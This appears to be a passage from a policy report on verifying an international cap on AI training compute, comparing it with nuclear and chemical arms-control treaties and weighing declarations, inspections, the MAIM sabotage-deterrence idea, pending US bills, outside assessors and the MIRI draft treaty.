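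The strongest reply to Baker is that a hidden cluster could finish training so quickly that governments might not have time to learn from failure. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities that inspectors missed under the older agreements. Part of Iraq's programme was in buildings next to the ones they inspected. The IAEA learned how far Iraq had got only after the 1991 Gulf War, and governments then gave its inspectors more power. They still had time to do this because Iraq had not yet finished a bomb after years of work. If 200,000 hidden chips could train a catastrophic model in two weeks, governments might not get the chance to strengthen verification after its first serious failure.

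Baker's second preparation partly answers this. If governments started inspections before such models were possible, they could make their mistakes while a missed training run would still do little damage.

A second reply is that even the best chip mechanism is useless if the chip's owner hides it from inspectors. In their later work, Baker and colleagues are more cautious about this than Baker was in 2023. They expect inspectors to struggle with well-hidden data centres and with training spread over many small clusters. Their suggestions include checking suppliers' records for the other specialised equipment that data centres need and looking for hidden rooms at declared sites.

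The older nuclear agreements had the same weakness, partly because their negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret facilities and report them, which did not happen in Iraq. An AI treaty that left intelligence agencies to find undeclared clusters would depend on the same assumption, and there would be much less time to discover that it was wrong.

Baker's optimism is therefore most convincing for a loose cap that governments adopt early, while a forbidden run still needs hundreds of thousands of chips, and least convincing for a strict cap on something a few thousand chips could do.

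## Who would declare private computing power, and who would judge disputes?

The Soviet government owned all 950 of the submarine launchers it declared in 1979. Some of the old American Atlas and Titan I silos were privately owned, but the negotiators left those out of the count. A compute cap could not leave out private owners, because companies own most AI chips. A government would have to declare equipment it doesn't own, which companies often rent to customers the government cannot identify. Some of its companies' chips would also be in countries outside the agreement.

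### Owners, customers and host countries

Suppose an American company owns 100,000 chips in Malaysia, rents 60,000 of them to a Chinese developer and uses the rest itself. Negotiators could assign the chips to countries in three ways:

| Chips count toward | United States | Malaysia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's country | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The country where they are | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
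| The user's country | 40,000 | 0 | 60,000 |

Location is the easiest of these to check, but none of the 100,000 chips would be counted if Malaysia hasn't joined the treaty. Counting by user comes closest to what a cap is meant to limit, but the figures change whenever a rental contract ends, and a customer can rent through a subsidiary elsewhere. A treaty could count chips by location and make cloud companies report their large customers separately.

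*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes each member responsible for the chips in its own territory. Members could not sell chips to countries outside the treaty, but those countries could still rent monitored chips located in member countries. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

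Each government would need domestic laws to make its companies comply. The MIRI researchers point out that Congress passed such a law in 1998 for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires inspections of the chemical industry. American inspectors also work permanently inside privately owned nuclear power plants and slaughterhouses.

Even with such laws, a government would depend on companies for its figures. The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows the risk. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in early December that he had not known of any diversion of chips to China through Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped there. If Washington had used Nvidia's count in a treaty declaration, Beijing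 could have accused the United States of making a false one, and it would have been hard to tell whether the company or the government was at fault.

Baker and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. Nuclear inspectors may presume that a state refusing to cooperate is hiding a violation, and an AI agreement could also make the refusal itself a violation. A government could not then excuse itself by blaming an uncooperative company.

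### What a declaration would contain

SALT II's data base had ten figures for each country. The register in the MIRI draft would list every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with its location, the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and the connections between them. Members would have 120 days to compile it and would update it at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, much as a disused launcher counted under SALT II until its owner dismantled it.

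A limit on training runs requires much more information. The draft bans most runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and regulates those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Before starting a regulated run, a developer would report all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing.

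A cloud company could not complete this second part alone, because it knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, but not necessarily what they are computing. The company would have to declare the chips, and the customer would have to declare the work. Inspectors could then compare the two declarations and ask for an explanation if, for example, a customer paid for 10,000 chips for a month but declared only a week's work.

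### What disclosure would cost

Competitors can work out from even a simple chip count how quickly a developer could train its next model. The training code is more valuable because it contains the methods that let one company get more out of the same chips than another. If Chinese inspectors read an American developer's code, they could help Chinese developers catch up, and American inspectors could likewise help American developers. Hashes and a neutral data centre would reduce this risk, but neither is ready to withstand a hostile intelligence service.

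Companies may already have fewer secrets from foreign governments than they think. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) claims that a state can spy on AI projects at most companies with a single undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program. If that is right, disclosure to a rival government would harm companies less than it appears to, but disclosure to commercial competitors, most of which cannot spy this way, would still do considerable harm.

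Inspections could also expose customers' private data. Training data can include medical records, bank data or classified documents, so the MIRI draft would allow inspectors only supervised access and require a log of what they viewed. Counting chips requires none of this material, but inspectors may need some of it to confirm that the chips are serving customers instead of training a model.

Model security is a harder problem. The draft's technical body could demand copies of a model during and after training. Each copy would give thieves another chance to steal the model, which they could then run anywhere. A leak from the inspectors could spread the abilities that the cap was supposed to contain. Testing the model on site and taking only the results off site would be safer.

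Owners might also lose some control of their equipment, because the draft permits devices that could switch off chips remotely if inspectors cannot verify compliance. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate power, and recommend requiring several parties to approve any use of these devices.

Companies could gain export sales in return. The United States restricts chip exports to whole countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. Baker and colleagues think reliable checks on how buyers use the chips could replace some of these restrictions, which would let American companies sell more.

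### Declared sites as targets

Rivals could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that data centres' vulnerability to attack could deter states from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If one state came close, it might lose control of the AI or use it to dominate its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rivals to act before either happened.

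*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of increasingly serious attacks that a state could make on a rival's AI project. The state would begin with spying, then use insiders or hackers to secretly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the site. According to the paper, defence is impractical because a data centre above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, while an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars. A state that expected sabotage would have little reason to start such a project. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate.

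Hendrycks and colleagues would put large data centres far from cities. They also propose that states agree not to fortify data centres, and compare leaving them exposed to the ABM Treaty, which kept both superpowers open to retaliation. Missile submarines, by contrast, contributed to stability by staying hidden.

MAIM could encourage owners to disclose their sites, because a rival has less reason to attack a site if it can confirm that the site only answers customers' questions. The threat of attack also gives states leverage to demand inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a treaty would hold without the threat of force.

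One reply is that a state can deter only activity it can detect. A large hidden cluster could finish a forbidden training run within weeks, and even at a known site, outsiders cannot yet reliably tell whether the chips are training a model or serving users. A rival that had to guess might attack an ordinary cloud provider, or wait until a dangerous model was finished and its owner had copied it elsewhere.

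The threat may also not be credible. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, but MAIM requires it to strike first, possibly at a nuclear power that has attacked nobody. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that bombing would probably be unnecessary, because cyberattacks can do serious damage and some leave little evidence. Using cyberattacks makes a first strike less dangerous, but a developer can repair its systems and resume from a saved copy.

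The main difficulty for a compute cap is that fear of attack encourages owners to scatter and hide their chips. If governments used declarations to choose targets, owners would soon declare less honestly. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections would reassure owners, but this works only if owners trust the other side not to attack anything that passes inspection.

The danger added by a declaration depends on the site. Epoch AI already publishes the locations of the largest data centres, so declaring them would give an attacker little new information. Floor plans, cable routes and the locations of small or military sites are more sensitive. Under START I, the two governments exchanged coordinates and site diagrams in a separate classified agreement, and an AI treaty could do the same.

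### Trade secrecy as a "current practice"

SALT II's ban on deliberate concealment exempted existing construction practices, such as building submarines under roofs. The nearest equivalent for AI is ordinary commercial secrecy. Companies encrypt their networks, buy land through little-known subsidiaries and make employees sign confidentiality agreements. They did this before anyone proposed a treaty, so it would be hard to prove that they were doing it to defeat verification.

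An exemption for commercial secrecy would damage a compute cap more than the shipyard exemption damaged SALT II, because a company can keep its records private indefinitely, while a submarine eventually had to leave its building hall. Companies could use the exemption to withhold the number of chips, the names of customers and the purpose of the work, which is most of what a verifier needs to know.

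The MIRI draft, by contrast, repeats the SALT-era ban on deliberate concealment but leaves out the exemption, and it counts cyber methods among national technical means. Under a literal reading, a company that tightened its network security against Chinese hackers could be accused of impeding verification. The draft does require monitoring to follow international law, as SALT II did, but states disagree about what international law allows in cyberspace.

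The IAEA offers a better model. It must take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" that its inspectors learn, which restricts what they may pass on but does not give companies a general right to refuse their questions. A compute treaty could similarly list a few facts that no company may withhold, such as chip counts, serial numbers, power supply and large customers, and protect the rest. It would also have to cover new secrecy practices, or a company could adopt stricter ones after the treaty began and describe them as ordinary security.

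### Regulators and outside assessors

Most existing institutions regulate companies, and the European Commission has the clearest legal powers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record the computing resources they used for training, and the Commission can demand those records. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. But the Act applies to models that companies offer in the EU and excludes purely military AI, so it would not cover a government's secret project. Evaluating a model also doesn't show how many chips are in a building.

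Members of the US Congress have made three proposals, none of which was law in early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to follow limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is one such input, so this comes close to a legal basis for a domestic compute cap. But most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

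Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the regulator could presumably ask about training compute when considering an application. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding proposal and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original July 2026 version required independent audits, incident reports and descriptions of each model, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would both leave testing to independent organisations.

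Some outside assessors already work inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Outside auditing may soon become more common, since the White House has told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

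These assessors may learn things about how a company uses its chips that no satellite or power meter could show. But they depend on the company's consent, and a rival government has little reason to trust people the company chose. Their work is more useful as practice for later inspectors, who would need legal powers.

### The US-China channel

In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", where Beijing uses "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on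 military crisis communications.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A channel between them would let each side alert the other to serious incidents. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

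None of this gives either government a right to the other's compute data or access to its data centres. The channel is more like the hotline between Washington and Moscow than the Standing Consultative Commission, because it is for warnings and the two governments have no agreement whose compliance they could discuss. It could still be a beginning, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before the commission.

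### Draft treaties

Researchers have gone further than governments. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. MIRI's 2025 draft describes the institutions in more detail.

It would create a technical body to run the register, organise inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the body's director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions.

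A member that suspected a violation would notify the country concerned, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the council could order extra monitoring, demand that the country surrender hardware, or call for sanctions.

It could also order a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and other members could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. Each country would receive at most 20 such inspections a year.

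These decisions require consensus, which is the weak point because the United States could block an inspection of an American site and China could block one of a Chinese site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The MIRI draft would keep inspectors permanently at declared data centres, so a veto would matter most for undeclared ones, which are the harder problem.

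The draft also allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, such as those of armed forces and intelligence agencies. This might make the treaty easier to accept, but it would tempt governments to classify more data centres as military.

The table compares the powers of these institutions and proposals.

| Institution or proposal | Can it demand compute data? | Can it inspect? | Can it settle a dispute between states? |
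|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, for models offered in the EU | It can evaluate models | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Probably, to enforce limits on inputs | Yes, through evaluators inside companies | No |
| MONITOR Act | Possibly, before approving a model | Through independent organisations | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Possibly, through audits | Through independent organisations | No |
| Assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI | Only what the company agrees to share | With the company's consent | No |
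| US-China dialogue and channel | No | No | It can only discuss one |
| MIRI draft treaty | Yes | Yes, but the US and China can veto challenge inspections | Yes, except against the US or China |

### A bilateral commission or an international agency?

The case for a bilateral commission is that the United States and China have most of the leading AI developers and would be the hardest parties to satisfy. Two governments can keep secrets more easily than fifty, and each will want to rely on its own evidence. The history of nuclear treaties also supports a bilateral approach. American and Soviet or Russian inspectors checked the INF Treaty, START I and New START directly, and Baker found no major failures, whereas the IAEA has never verified a limit on a superpower's arsenal.

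The United States and the Soviet Union owned all the launchers the Standing Consultative Commission discussed, but an American-Chinese commission would have to deal with chips made in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and data centres in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. The governments of those places would have no seat. The new commission would also depend on relations between two rivals, as the Standing Consultative Commission did.

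An international agency could work in all these places. Malaysia might well prefer neutral inspectors to Chinese officials checking an American-owned building. An agency could also collect chipmakers' records under one set of secrecy rules, with criminal penalties for staff who leaked them. The IAEA already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. It inspects those in Taiwan, which is outside the nuclear treaty, under a three-way agreement that includes the United States. The MIRI researchers suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories, although Beijing would have to accept it.

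An agency would have drawbacks too. More people would see the secrets, and intelligence services might withhold tips about undeclared sites to protect their sources. The agency also could not force the United States or China to open a building.

An agency could track chips from the factory and inspect data centres in third countries, while a bilateral commission dealt with American and Chinese complaints about each other. The MIRI draft comes close to this, because its technical body would pass all its information to both governments, which would also run their own verification. But it mistakenly gives both governments a veto over challenge inspections. A rule like the Chemical Weapons Convention's would be better if they accepted it.

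Neither body could make a superpower accept a verdict. If the United States and China could not agree, each would decide for itself whether to do nothing about its suspicions, leave the treaty or act against the other's data centres. The MIRI draft allows for "protective actions" against persistent violators, which might include disabling their chips. This last resort is close to the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect without a treaty.
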